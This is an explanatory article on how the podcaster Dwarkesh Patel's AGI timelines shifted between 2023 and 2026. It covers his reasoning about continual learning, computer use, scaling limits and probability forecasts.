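# How Dwarkesh Patel's AGI forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened again in 2026

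## The podcast, its host and the question of when AGI arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and researchers disagree by decades about when it will be built. Many of them have debated the question on Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast. In June 2025, Patel wrote in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) that trying to use AI in his own work had lengthened his forecast. Seventeen months later, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030.

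Patel came to the subject as an interviewer. Born in India in 2000, he moved to the United States at eight and started the podcast in 2020, while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He first called it The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century dinner club in Birmingham. In an August 2024 progress update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled that for two years he was continually about two months away from quitting, usually to found a start-up built on someone else's language model. By the time of that update, he had an audience in the hundreds of thousands.

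Patel spends a lot of time preparing for each interview, reading about the guest's field and collecting questions as he goes. The conversations usually last about two hours and sometimes nearly three. AI is his main subject, but he covers many others. In March 2026 the home page of the Dwarkesh Podcast listed interviews with Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, alongside episodes on Renaissance Florence and the Cold War. Patel also publishes essays there, and his June 2025 essay was first on the page's list of most popular items, ahead of every interview.

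People who build AI listen to Patel's podcast. In TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), an entry in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, Tharin Pillay called the show "vital listening for those working on the technology". The Economist's *Dwarkesh Patel*, an April 2025 podcast episode, introduced him as Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster. Part of the show's appeal is its technical level. Patel recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that after one episode with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, listeners wrote their own blog posts and flashcards to explain the concepts. For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, in September 2026, Patel (2026) brought together three working researchers, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, because he wanted the details of what was happening at the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz's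 *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) is a point-by-point commentary on Patel's conversation with Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback.

Patel openly acknowledges that he does no AI research. "I'm not an AI researcher," he wrote in the June 2025 essay, just before disagreeing with two people who are AI researchers. He had ended an earlier post with a similar disclaimer, which Mercury, a financial company with its own magazine, quoted in a 2024 profile. In it he said that his day job was podcasting, but that confidentiality or lack of time kept better-placed people from writing such a post. In November 2026, a reader asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. Patel (2026) answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he did use it daily, and that whether he had a real job was "debatable".

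TIME noted a complaint that podcasts like his are too friendly to technology leaders and let them ramble unchallenged. His friendships with some guests are more relevant to his forecasts, because they make it harder to tell his own judgment from theirs (he calls Douglas a friend in the November 2026 essay). But he has not simply adopted the industry's views. In May 2026, in TRIGGERnometry's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), he said Silicon Valley regards him as a skeptic because he expected the decisive change in five to ten years, when others expected it almost at once.

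In 2025 Patel and Gavin Leech published *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019-2025*, a book based mostly on his podcast interviews. The title refers to the practice of improving AI mainly by training it with more computing power. Most of the vocabulary in the debate over AGI timelines developed around that practice.

### How language models learn

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means adjusting them.

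In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model receives an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and training adjusts its weights until it predicts each next word fragment well. In *Dwarkesh Patel*, a July 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave the usual explanation for why the model learns more than word prediction, which is that it cannot predict the next line of a scientific paper or a computer program very well without picking up some science and some programming.

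*Scaling* is doing this with more computing power ("compute"), which in practice means bigger models and more text. The prediction error falls so regularly as compute rises that researchers can estimate the result of a larger training run in advance. Patel said compute for the leading systems had grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Nine years at that rate multiplies compute roughly 260,000 times, which fits his phrase "hundreds of thousands of times". He told Limitless Podcast that he had asked many researchers why scaling works and concluded that nobody understands it.

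The recipe also has much lower *sample efficiency* than people do, meaning it produces less improvement from each example or attempt. Patel estimates that a person reaches eighteen on less than a tenth of the information that goes into a language model.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples or tasks. It is like a well-read cook practicing one restaurant's menu for two weeks before opening night. The training changes the model's weights again, so the effect lasts, but someone has to choose the material and run the training.

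The kind of further training that matters most here is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a math problem with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. Training then strengthens whatever led to the successes. Patel described the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model, in which the model sees worked solutions to some math problems, then tries the rest by itself and is rewarded for right answers. The method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. It also needs an automatic check, which isn't available when success depends on people's taste.

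*In-context learning* happens during use, without changing the model's weights. The user supplies instructions, documents or corrections, and the model adapts to them well but loses them when the session ends. Software can save a summary of this material and load it into the next session.

*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience and feedback while doing a job. Human employees do this routinely. After a year in the same kitchen, a cook knows that the left oven runs hot, which fish supplier cheats and how the owner wants complaints handled, though nobody designed a course to teach her these things. AI systems do not learn this way, and much of the argument over Patel's forecasts is about how much that matters and whether they need to.

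Two more terms describe things an AI might do with what it has learned. *Computer use* is operating websites and programs through the screen, as a person does when booking a flight. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of the research. A machine shop does something similar on a smaller scale when it makes parts for its own next, more precise machines.

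### What counts as AGI

"Nearly all cognitive work" is open to dispute, and people often mean different things by AGI. In December 2025, Patel defined it as the complete automation of 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, which one could in principle count. This standard is demanding because it requires automating whole jobs. If software handles nine-tenths of a bookkeeper's tasks and a person must still do the rest, the job does not count as automated.

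On TRIGGERnometry, he described a more everyday test, in which an AI is given Zoom and an email account and has to do the work of a remote employee. He guessed that perhaps 40 percent of people do that kind of work. A system could pass this test and still be unable to do plumbing, so people who define AGI as doing everything a human can, including manual work, will give a later date even if they agree on all the facts.

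Superintelligence is a higher bar, and its definition is no more settled. In the November 2026 essay, Patel requires AI to match the best human experts in every field. In July 2025 he had emphasized what many copies of a merely human-level system could do together: firms could duplicate the most skilled worker without limit and pool what every copy learned. Christiano uses another threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Patel reported that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance, absent any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

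People can disagree about timelines simply because they define terms differently. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, appeared on the show in an episode titled "AGI is still a decade away", and part of the conversation was about "agents", AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, had declared 2025 the year of agents only a day earlier, but then noticed that Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern one might hire, which demands much more than Willison's own definition. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, found a decade absurdly long for agents but less strange if Karpathy in effect meant full AGI.

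### How to read a timeline

In this debate, a *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each possible date. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving. Patel calls such dates 50/50 bets.

A median doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. In June 2025 Patel described his own distributions as "super wide", and in the same passage he called misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than us, with goals that differ from ours) in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". That is consistent with a median years later than 2028. He also described AGI timelines as lognormal, meaning that much of the probability falls in the nearer years and the rest in a long, thin tail of later ones.

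Because of the tail, two forecasts that look different can express the same view. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster considers six arrival years for AGI equally likely: 2027, 2029, 2032, 2036, 2039 and 2047. Three of the six are 2032 or earlier, so she can fairly say "50 percent by 2032". The average of the six is 2035, so she can also fairly say "AGI in ten years". Karpathy's decade seems closer to the second kind of statement. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Karpathy draws on fifteen years of experience, averages things out, and it feels like a decade.

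Forecasts can also differ because they are about different milestones. In June 2025 Patel made two bets about particular abilities, each at even odds. The first was that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing the receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. A month later he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 percent, according to the show notes of the Limitless Podcast.

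These three numbers are consistent. Anything that can do nearly all cognitive work can also do the taxes, so AGI by any given date can be no more likely than the tax-preparing AI by that date. But an AI that files a correct return may still be bad at running the business, so a forecaster could win the 2028 bet and learn little about 2040. The increase from 50 percent by 2032 to 60 percent by 2040 is small for eight years. Although the two milestones differ, that is about what one would expect from a distribution with most of its weight early and a long tail.

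*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a late-2026 conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, but that date alone would hide the sizable chance he gave to an upheaval within about two years. Kokotajlo put the chance of the same event above 50 percent, and the two agreed that the gap between them was not huge.

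Patel's 2032 and 2030 dates also don't show that his forecast moved by two years, because they are for different developments. The 2032 date was for learning on the job, at even odds. The 2030 date is for superintelligence, and he gave no percentage but said it could plausibly come as early as 2027. His 2026 views on superintelligence allow a fairer comparison. Patel wrote that earlier that year he would have put it at least "the better part of a decade" away, and by November he expected it in about four years at most.

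## What he forecast before June 2025

Before his June 2025 essay, Patel seems to have given odds for AGI by a particular year only twice, both times for 2040. He put the chance at 70 percent in December 2023 and at 60 percent in *The Scaling Era*. These forecasts do not really support reading the essay as a conversion from short timelines to long ones.

### The Believer and the Skeptic

The 70 percent comes from *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), which is mostly a debate between two made-up characters, a Believer and a Skeptic, about whether training ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Patel saw reason to expect AI that could automate most cognitive labor by 2040 or much sooner if scaling kept working, but it seemed much further away if scaling didn't.

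The Skeptic begins with a shortage of text. By a rough extrapolation, an AI good enough to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The largest models used around 10²⁵, according to Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, a review of Patel's book, so this AI would need 10¹⁰ times as much computation. The efficient way to use extra computation is to increase the size of the model and the amount of text by the same factor. That would require 100,000 times as much text, and the Skeptic expects the good text to run out within a year. Images, more efficient algorithms and repeated passes over the same material would help, but nowhere near enough.

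The factor of 100,000 is only as reliable as the estimate of 10³⁵ operations it is based on. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder whom Patel interviewed for the book, estimated that an AGI training run would take 10²⁹ or 10³⁰ operations. By the same rule, a run of that size would need roughly 100 to 300 times as much text, which would still be a serious shortage but a much smaller one.

The Believer answers that models can produce their own training material, through *synthetic data* (text that a model writes) and *self-play* (practice on its own attempts). If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, rewarding that success would soon raise the rate to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and the model could move on to something harder. It only has to be better at judging its work than at producing it. Patel reported that almost all the researchers he talked to at the big AI companies were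 confident this would work, though they told him they couldn't give specifics. The Skeptic discounts the confidence of people with a financial interest in scaling, and thinks reinforcement learning had so far only brought out abilities that models already had.

Each character turned out to be partly right. The Believer's proposal is close to what researchers now call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In July 2025, Patel said on the Limitless Podcast that reinforcement learning on math and coding problems seemed to be working, while pretraining seemed to be reaching a plateau.

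The two also disagree about whether scaling had worked even up to 2023. The Believer points out that prediction error had fallen steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that scores on standard tests had risen. OpenAI had also predicted the performance of GPT-4, its best model at the time, from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. The Skeptic objects that the tests mostly measure memory. One question in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, is who was president when Bill Clinton was born. Unsurprisingly, a model trained on the internet can answer Harry Truman.

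The Skeptic would rather know whether a model can do a job over a month. The essay's closest test was SWE-bench, which requires working changes to real software projects. GPT-4 succeeded on 1.7 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude 2 on 4.8 percent. The Skeptic also complains that models learn very little from their training data. They had been trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, yet a model could name Tom Cruise's mother and fail to name her son. The Skeptic argues that perhaps even two billion years' worth would not be enough.

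In notes after the debate, the Skeptic adds that models lack *insight learning*. A child who is told that the sun is at the center of the solar system immediately understands the night sky differently. A model can't reorganize everything it has learned about astronomy after reading Copernicus once. Training adjusts its weights in many small steps, so it has to be trained on the same idea repeatedly in different contexts. The Believer hopes that larger models will develop better ways of learning on their own. Patel said he didn't understand these topics well enough to know what they implied for scaling.

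So part of Patel's 2025 argument predates the 2025 experience he gave as his reason. The Skeptic's case included inefficient learning and poor performance on long tasks eighteen months earlier, when Patel was reasoning from test scores and how companies train models. The 2023 essay does not include his later example of an employee who gets better at a particular job through months of correction. Its complaint about insight learning is related, but concerns how quickly one new idea changes what a learner already knows.

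### Seventy percent, then sixty

Patel then gave his own tentative odds, no longer writing as the characters. He gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the Skeptic was right and that language models and anything much like them would fail. By AGI he seems to have meant AI that could automate most cognitive labor, including AI research. That is a somewhat lower bar than the 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs he specified in December 2025.

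These are rough numbers. They add up to 100 percent, which leaves no chance that scaling succeeds in 2045 or that a quite different method succeeds by 2040. They also don't include a median. If Patel had spread his 70 points evenly over the years from 2024 through 2040, he would have reached 50 percent in early 2036. With more weight on the nearer years, as in the lognormal shape he described in 2025, he would have reached it sooner, perhaps in the early 2030s. Either way, his median would have been several years after 2027.

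Patel thought he might be too cautious. The leading AI companies had mostly stopped publishing their research, so he assumed that what he didn't know would shorten his timelines. But if he expected the evidence he hadn't seen to support earlier dates, he should already have moved his forecast earlier.

Patel's next published forecast, in *The Scaling Era*, put the odds for 2040 at 60 percent, ten points lower than his previous figure. Arena gives the book's cutoff as November 2024, and the digital edition came out in March 2025, so he probably settled on the number between those dates. His published odds had therefore fallen before he wrote the essay about longer timelines. When the 60 percent came up on the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, one of the hosts was quoting it from the book.

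A ten-point difference between two rough estimates may not mean much. If his view did change, the change was probably larger than ten points, because the 70 percent was for AGI through scaling and the usual improvements, while the 60 percent appears to cover AGI by any route, which is at least as likely.

When the host asked what had most influenced the 60 percent, Patel cited the abilities that models still lacked and a general intuition that things take longer than people think, rather than any guest. He also defended skeptics for moving the goalposts. He argued that models had passed the tests that were supposed to require general intelligence and AGI still hadn't arrived, so the tests must have left something out. The host placed him in the "moderate camp", which seems right.

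Also that spring, the hosts of TBPN, a technology talk show, asked Patel how likely AI was to stall for fifty years or more. He said 10 to 20 percent, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025), and nearly all of that was for the possibility that deep learning is the wrong approach altogether. He thought it unlikely that governments or a frightened public would stop AI.

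The two estimates are fairly consistent. A 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040 leaves 40 percent for later or never. Subtracting the 10 to 20 percent for a fifty-year stall leaves about 20 to 30 percent for the years between 2040 and the mid-2070s. The forecast is very wide, with a median before 2040.

### Why he seemed to expect AGI sooner

A regular listener could still have thought that Patel expected AGI within a few years. In June 2024 he talked with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for more than four hours and put "2027 AGI" in the episode's title. The date was Aschenbrenner's, but it was natural to assume that Patel agreed, because in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* he introduced him as a friend and as probably the most significant of three people who had taught him about AI.

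The strongest evidence that he did lean toward short timelines comes from an interview the following month on a podcast run by the investment company Fundrise. In the episode, *Are we vastly underestimating AI?*, the host, Ben Miller, asked him about the world in five to seven years, or around 2031. Patel answered several questions as if AGI would already exist by then. On median household income, for example, he imagined world output increasing a thousandfold. When Miller then asked about the stock market, Patel said there were "worlds in which AI doesn't happen within the next five years". He would probably not have put it that way if he had thought AGI by 2029 very unlikely.

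But in the same conversation, he said that AGI might be decades away, and described how he might explain in 2040 why nothing had happened. He would say that people had watched models pick up more and more specific patterns from the internet and mistaken this for growing general intelligence, and that the data had then run out. When Miller asked what he would want to find out from himself in 2030, Patel chose the number of years until superintelligence. He said the number could be negative, meaning that superintelligence had already arrived, but he could also imagine it not arriving until 2100.

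Patel told Miller that he had sounded confident because he was trying to explain how some people in San Francisco think, and that he himself had "a ton of uncertainty". He also said that he would try to argue the opposite of whatever position Miller took. The interview is therefore weak evidence that Patel expected AGI by any particular date, but it shows that he took an early arrival seriously.

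His January 31, 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, could leave a similar impression. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) reprinted, Patel argues that even people who expect human-level AI soon underestimate how different the world will be, because firms could copy and merge AI workers in ways that are impossible with people. This claim is about what happens after human-level AI arrives, so he could have made it even if he expected AGI in 2060.

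He was just as noncommittal that March in *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode with his friends Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. When Douglas asked how he was preparing for fast timelines, Patel replied that if timelines were fast, people would make the most important decisions in history within about six months, and it might be useful to have an AI podcast then. Bricken said he had stopped paying into his retirement account. Patel had prepared by putting some advertising income into shares of the chipmaker Nvidia and, he joked, by never looking into opening a retirement account. Buying Nvidia is a bet on demand for AI chips, which could boom for years without AGI.

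He also said that within the past week he had changed his mind about "some pretty fundamental things" to do with an intelligence explosion, after talking to researchers from the group Epoch. He didn't say in which direction. The researchers were probably Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom he interviewed that spring for an episode called "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". In April he had released another called "2027 Intelligence Explosion", so the episode titles don't indicate his own timeline.

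In none of these statements did Patel put a number on a short timeline. He may have been more excited in private, especially in 2024. When he wrote in June 2025 that his timelines had lengthened, he was presumably describing a real change in his expectations, but his published numbers hardly show it. That June he gave even odds of AI that learns on the job by 2032, which is, if anything, earlier than his 2023 estimate implied for AGI.

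### Complaints about usefulness

Patel's dissatisfaction with the models is easier to trace than the dates he forecast. In June 2024 he told Aschenbrenner that no model released in the past year had clearly surpassed GPT-4, certainly not as something one could work with like a colleague. He said companies would boast about a few extra points on MMLU. He could see why models were good at answering questions, since the internet is full of text to learn that from, but he asked where the equivalent training data was for understanding a Zoom call or piecing together a project from a Slack conversation. Aschenbrenner thought researchers might take six months to three years to solve the related problem of getting models to think for much longer. Patel asked why anyone should expect that to be easy, given how long evolution took to produce deliberate thought.

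By March 2025 he was making the point in economic terms. According to *Dwarkesh Patel Explains How AI Could Radically Improve Civilization* (2025), a partial transcript of the TBPN interview, he said he didn't use AI more because the models weren't useful enough, not because of the price, which was something like two cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). TBPN Digest adds that he pointed to call centers, where people still had their jobs, and blamed the models rather than the products built on them. He expected the breakthrough for agents to come from a major AI company that designed a model for computer use. In the question-and-answer episode the same week, he said that models lacked the long-term coherence needed to build a successful company, since even getting an office is complicated.

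Patel put the complaint about feedback in print on April 21, in *Questions about the Future of AI*. He wrote that building small apps for his podcast had left him "more bearish" about the economic value of the models of the day. He couldn't give them feedback that made them better over time, and they couldn't cope with messy details that nobody had anticipated. He suggested that the models might be missing a kind of training between pretraining, which he compared to skimming every textbook ever written, and in-context learning. In this training, a model would update its weights by reflecting on feedback or by writing practice problems for itself.

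Patel was judging the systems of spring 2025 and did not yet connect any of this to a date. He immediately gave a reason not to judge them too harshly. The personal computers of the early 1980s weren't very useful either, he said, and a steam engine would have been useless to a village in 1500 because the technologies that made it valuable did not exist yet. By that reasoning, the apps might have disappointed him because the world had not yet adapted to the models. By June he had decided that the main problem was how the models learn, and he lengthened his forecast.

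## June 2025: why his attempts to automate podcast work lengthened his forecast

On June 2, 2025, Patel (2025) published an essay subtitled "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". It was partly a reply to Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had told him on the podcast in May that AI could automate white-collar work within five years. He had already made much of this argument to them in that episode, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (reinforcement learning and large language models). Douglas suggested that models would start learning on the job within a year or two, and that the obstacles were more social than technical. Patel answered that nobody had stopped him from trying to use models for his own work, but the models lacked some abilities that people have.

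### Three jobs at five out of ten

Patel estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for post-production. He wanted models to make automatic transcripts read as if a person had edited them, and to find clips worth posting on Twitter. He also tried writing essays with a model, passage by passage. He scored the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs, which he called impressive, but he kept paying people to do the work.

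He thought these jobs should suit language models unusually well because each is short and self-contained, and begins and ends with text, which the models have been trained on most. A model that can't run a whole business might lack any of a dozen abilities, but if it also does poorly at tidying a transcript, the problem is probably more basic.

On the Limitless Podcast in July, Patel added that the tasks didn't depend on anything he had said a month earlier. This is slightly at odds with his conclusion that models fail because they can't build up context over months. Presumably he meant that anyone can understand the assignment on the first day, but it takes much longer to learn how he likes it done.

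The score is a rough impression. One number covers three different jobs, and Patel didn't explain how he arrived at it or how he would have scored a new human editor. He had also been using AI for podcast work for at least a year. The online publication Every interviewed him in July 2024, and its *Transcript* (2024) includes a segment on his use of AI in post-production. According to Every's *Best of the Podcast*, he had adopted the tools before they were good enough to be useful, and was now benefiting from having started early. Models improved a good deal over the following year, so by June 2025 he was probably judging them by a higher standard, as possible replacements for an employee.

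Still, when a host of the Limitless Podcast asked whether building the tools had taught him more about when AI was coming than his interviews had, he said yes.

### Why he blamed the way models learn

Patel's explanation starts with what he learned from managing people. He thinks employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice, and that raw intelligence matters less. Few managers would dispute this. He told the Limitless Podcast that a new hire isn't much help for the first three to six months, however smart she is. His own editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience responds to.

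Patel's best evidence for his diagnosis is that a model improves within a session and then loses the improvement. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for roughly the first four paragraphs are bad. He then rewrites a paragraph himself and shows the model what he wanted, and its suggestions for the next one are good. The weights haven't changed, so the model must have been capable of good suggestions already and lacked only some knowledge of his taste. It loses that knowledge when the session ends, and he compared the experience to working with an employee who has amnesia. The 5 out of 10 is weaker evidence, since a mediocre score could have many causes.

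Patel found that he could keep adjusting the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a session, without getting anything close to the improvement he saw in people. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one detailed notes on what went wrong. If the second student reads the notes and still can't play Charlie Parker, the teacher improves the notes for a third. Students taught this way would not learn the instrument because they never get to practice.

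Patel saw firsthand that prompts gave disappointing results, but his explanation is only an analogy to a physical skill, where written instructions are least useful. Written instructions work better for editing. Newspapers have long used style guides to train copy editors, though always alongside other training.

Another remedy would be to keep one session going indefinitely. In July, a host of the Limitless Podcast proposed doing this with a context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once) of a billion tokens. The best models at the time could handle one or two million. Patel objected that this would take too much computation. Models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. A billion tokens is a thousand times as long as a million, so it would require a million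 times as many comparisons. Patel said that companies such as DeepSeek had found ways to reduce the computation by a fixed factor, but that nobody had eliminated the quadratic growth in seven years.

He underestimated how much existing context windows could hold, though. He said that one or two million tokens was at most an hour of conversation. A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, or roughly eighty hours of talk, so there was room for many corrections to a transcript.

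Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gets around the limit by periodically compressing the session into a summary and continuing from that. Patel found that after doing this, it often reversed an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary omitted the reason for the change. He expected summaries to be even less reliable in fields other than software engineering, because less of what matters in them is written down. That is plausible, but he gave no examples.

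Further training could make the lessons permanent. Reinforcement learning can make a model very good at a task, but someone first has to build an *environment*, a practice version of the task with a way to score each attempt. Patel's editors never needed a separate environment for each part of their job. In May, Patel had asked Douglas whether AI companies would have to build one for every skill, which might take a decade. Douglas said it was a question of efficiency. A company can pay people to design the practice in detail, or spend more on computing power and let the model keep trying until it succeeds.

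Douglas suspected that a feedback loop built for the Dwarkesh Podcast would make models incredible at whatever Patel wanted, but he conceded that Patel had no way to set one up. He also said it would be hard to automate. When Claude writes code for Douglas that is 90 percent right, he sometimes closes the suggestion and copies out the part he needs, which a system that learned from his clicks could easily count as a rejection by mistake. They agreed that Patel couldn't set up such a loop in the spring of 2025, but disagreed about how long that would remain true. Patel didn't mention trying to train a model himself, so this step of his argument is based on how reinforcement learning works and how his editors learned rather than on his hundred hours.

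He returned to his April suggestion that a model might write its own practice problems, but he now thought this "just sounds really hard" and didn't know how well it would work across different kinds of tasks. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to the current kind of model, so he didn't expect it within the next few years. He told the Limitless Podcast that for reasoning, by contrast, there had been an obvious thing to try, which was training on math and programming problems.

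This is the weakest step. If an outsider sees no obvious method, that is mostly evidence that AI companies haven't published one, and Patel himself had noted in 2023 that the leading companies had largely stopped publishing.

Patel also used the argument to explain why large companies had not reorganized themselves around AI. He thought the main reason was that it is hard to get humanlike work out of the models, while some people blamed stodgy management. On the Limitless Podcast he compared OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion a year with the roughly $60 trillion that the world pays in wages. But stodgy management would also produce a gap between the two, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

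### If progress had stopped that day

In the essay, Patel quoted Bricken's view that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled completely. Bricken argued that the tasks are so valuable, and data about them so easy to collect, that automating them would pay. In the original conversation, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, he added that this held even if companies had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that the existing algorithms were good enough, given enough of the right data, and that the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries.

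Patel thought that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would go away. Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's newest model, could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a person because he couldn't teach the model his preferences over time. Without progress in continual learning, he didn't think more data would help much. Models would do many subtasks fairly well, but companies would still need employees.

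Part of the disagreement is that Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about jobs, and a company could automate most of the tasks in an office while keeping many of the people. The rest is a real dispute about how much a worker has to learn from a particular employer. When Patel asked what data they had in mind, Douglas imagined training on recordings of every screen in America. A model trained on those recordings would learn a lot about how people edit transcripts, but Patel claims it still wouldn't learn how he wants his edited, and couldn't learn that by working for him.

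He gave no calculation for the 25 percent, and his experience was with three small jobs at one media business, so the number is mostly a guess about other people's work. No one can check it directly, because progress didn't stop. Even a loss of 15 percent of white-collar jobs, which fits his estimate, would be a severe shock to any economy.

### Why he didn't expect AI to do his taxes by the end of 2026

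The essay's second argument, about computer use, draws little on his work with the podcast tools, which handled text. Patel wrote that Douglas and Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. His example was an AI that could do his taxes on request. It would search his email, Slack messages and Amazon orders, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask him about the doubtful ones and submit the return.

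Douglas had been more cautious than that. When Patel pressed him in May about what models could do by the end of 2026, he said a model would "absolutely" be able to handle receipts for company expense reports. He said only that the whole job depended on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to train a model for it, though he thought a month of one person's effort would be enough for much of it. Patel was unimpressed by an agent that needed special training for taxes, because he wanted to know whether models could do things nobody had trained them to do.

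Patel's first reason for betting against the forecast was the time and computing power that each attempt takes. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. In that time, a model could attempt sixty math problems of two minutes each and get a score for every one. Processing images of the screen adds to the computing power each attempt needs. When Patel brought up the images in May, Douglas said they were "not that bad". Bricken thought that models, like people, could practice the hard parts of a long task separately.

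There was also a shortage of data. Language models had the internet to learn from, but nobody had a comparable amount of data on people using computers. Patel quoted *How to fully automate software engineering* by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), which their company, Mechanize, had published three days before his essay. They asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little regardless of computing power.

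Mechanize made that comparison about software engineering, but Patel applied it to computer use. This weakens it as a reason to expect computer use to lag, because AI was improving fastest at programming. If programming was also short of data, the shortage didn't prevent rapid progress. Patel acknowledged that a model might learn a lot about screens and menus from text alone, or that reinforcement learning might need less data than he supposed, but he hadn't seen any public evidence that models had come to need less data.

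His remaining reason was that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. He wrote that DeepSeek's recipe for training a reasoning model looks simple on paper, yet it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. (It was closer to eighteen months, from March 2023 to the preview of o1 in September 2024.) Computer use seemed much messier than math, so he expected it to take longer. He gave the same answer to the idea that models could program millions of toy websites and practice on them.

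In May Patel had offered a gloomier comparison. Google researchers trained a language model on two trillion tokens in 2007, a decade before the invention of the transformer, the design that today's language models use. Patel asked whether the computer-use demonstrations of 2025 might be equally premature. Douglas answered that computer use wasn't fundamentally different from software engineering, only slightly harder to score. He said it had fallen behind because AI companies were short of people and had put them on coding, which was more valuable. Both explanations fit the poor demonstrations, and Patel could not test them from outside the companies. They led to different forecasts, because if Douglas was right, computer use would improve quickly once the companies made it a priority.

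### The dates

Patel gave even odds that AI could prepare a small business's taxes by 2028, a date he based on the history of language models. He thought computer use was where language had been with GPT-2, and that doing the taxes was the equivalent of GPT-4. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Four years from mid-2025 would be 2029, slightly later than his date. He thought some factors would slow computer use down, including the missing data and the long wait for a score, while others would speed it up, including smarter models to start from and many more researchers, and that these might even out. He also expected very good demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but of systems that couldn't complete a week-long project.

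Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by 2032. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences, the channel and the audience as well as a human editor would. His only argument for the date was that seven years is a long time in AI, since seven years earlier GPT-1 had just come out. His experience with the podcast tools had therefore given him a reason to think that AI lacked something important, but no way to tell whether developing it would take three years or fifteen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who agreed with much of the essay, gave even odds by the end of 2028 in a reply below it.

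He then gave a reason to expect AGI either fairly soon or much later. Five more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply the computing power used in training about a thousand times, and he didn't think the supply of chips and electricity, or the share of the economy available for training, could keep up beyond 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easier ones. He summarized this as "this decade or bust", and explained that "bust" meant a lower chance of AGI in each later year.

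To illustrate such a decline roughly, suppose that his 50 percent by 2032 and the 60 percent by 2040 associated with his July interview were about the same event. If an event has the same chance *h* of happening each year, the probability that it hasn't happened after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. From 2025 to 2032, (1 − *h*)⁷ = 0.5, so *h* is about 9.4 percent. From 2032 to 2040, the probability that it hasn't happened falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so (1 − *h*)⁸ = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and *h* is about 2.8 percent. The yearly chance would have dropped by more than two-thirds.

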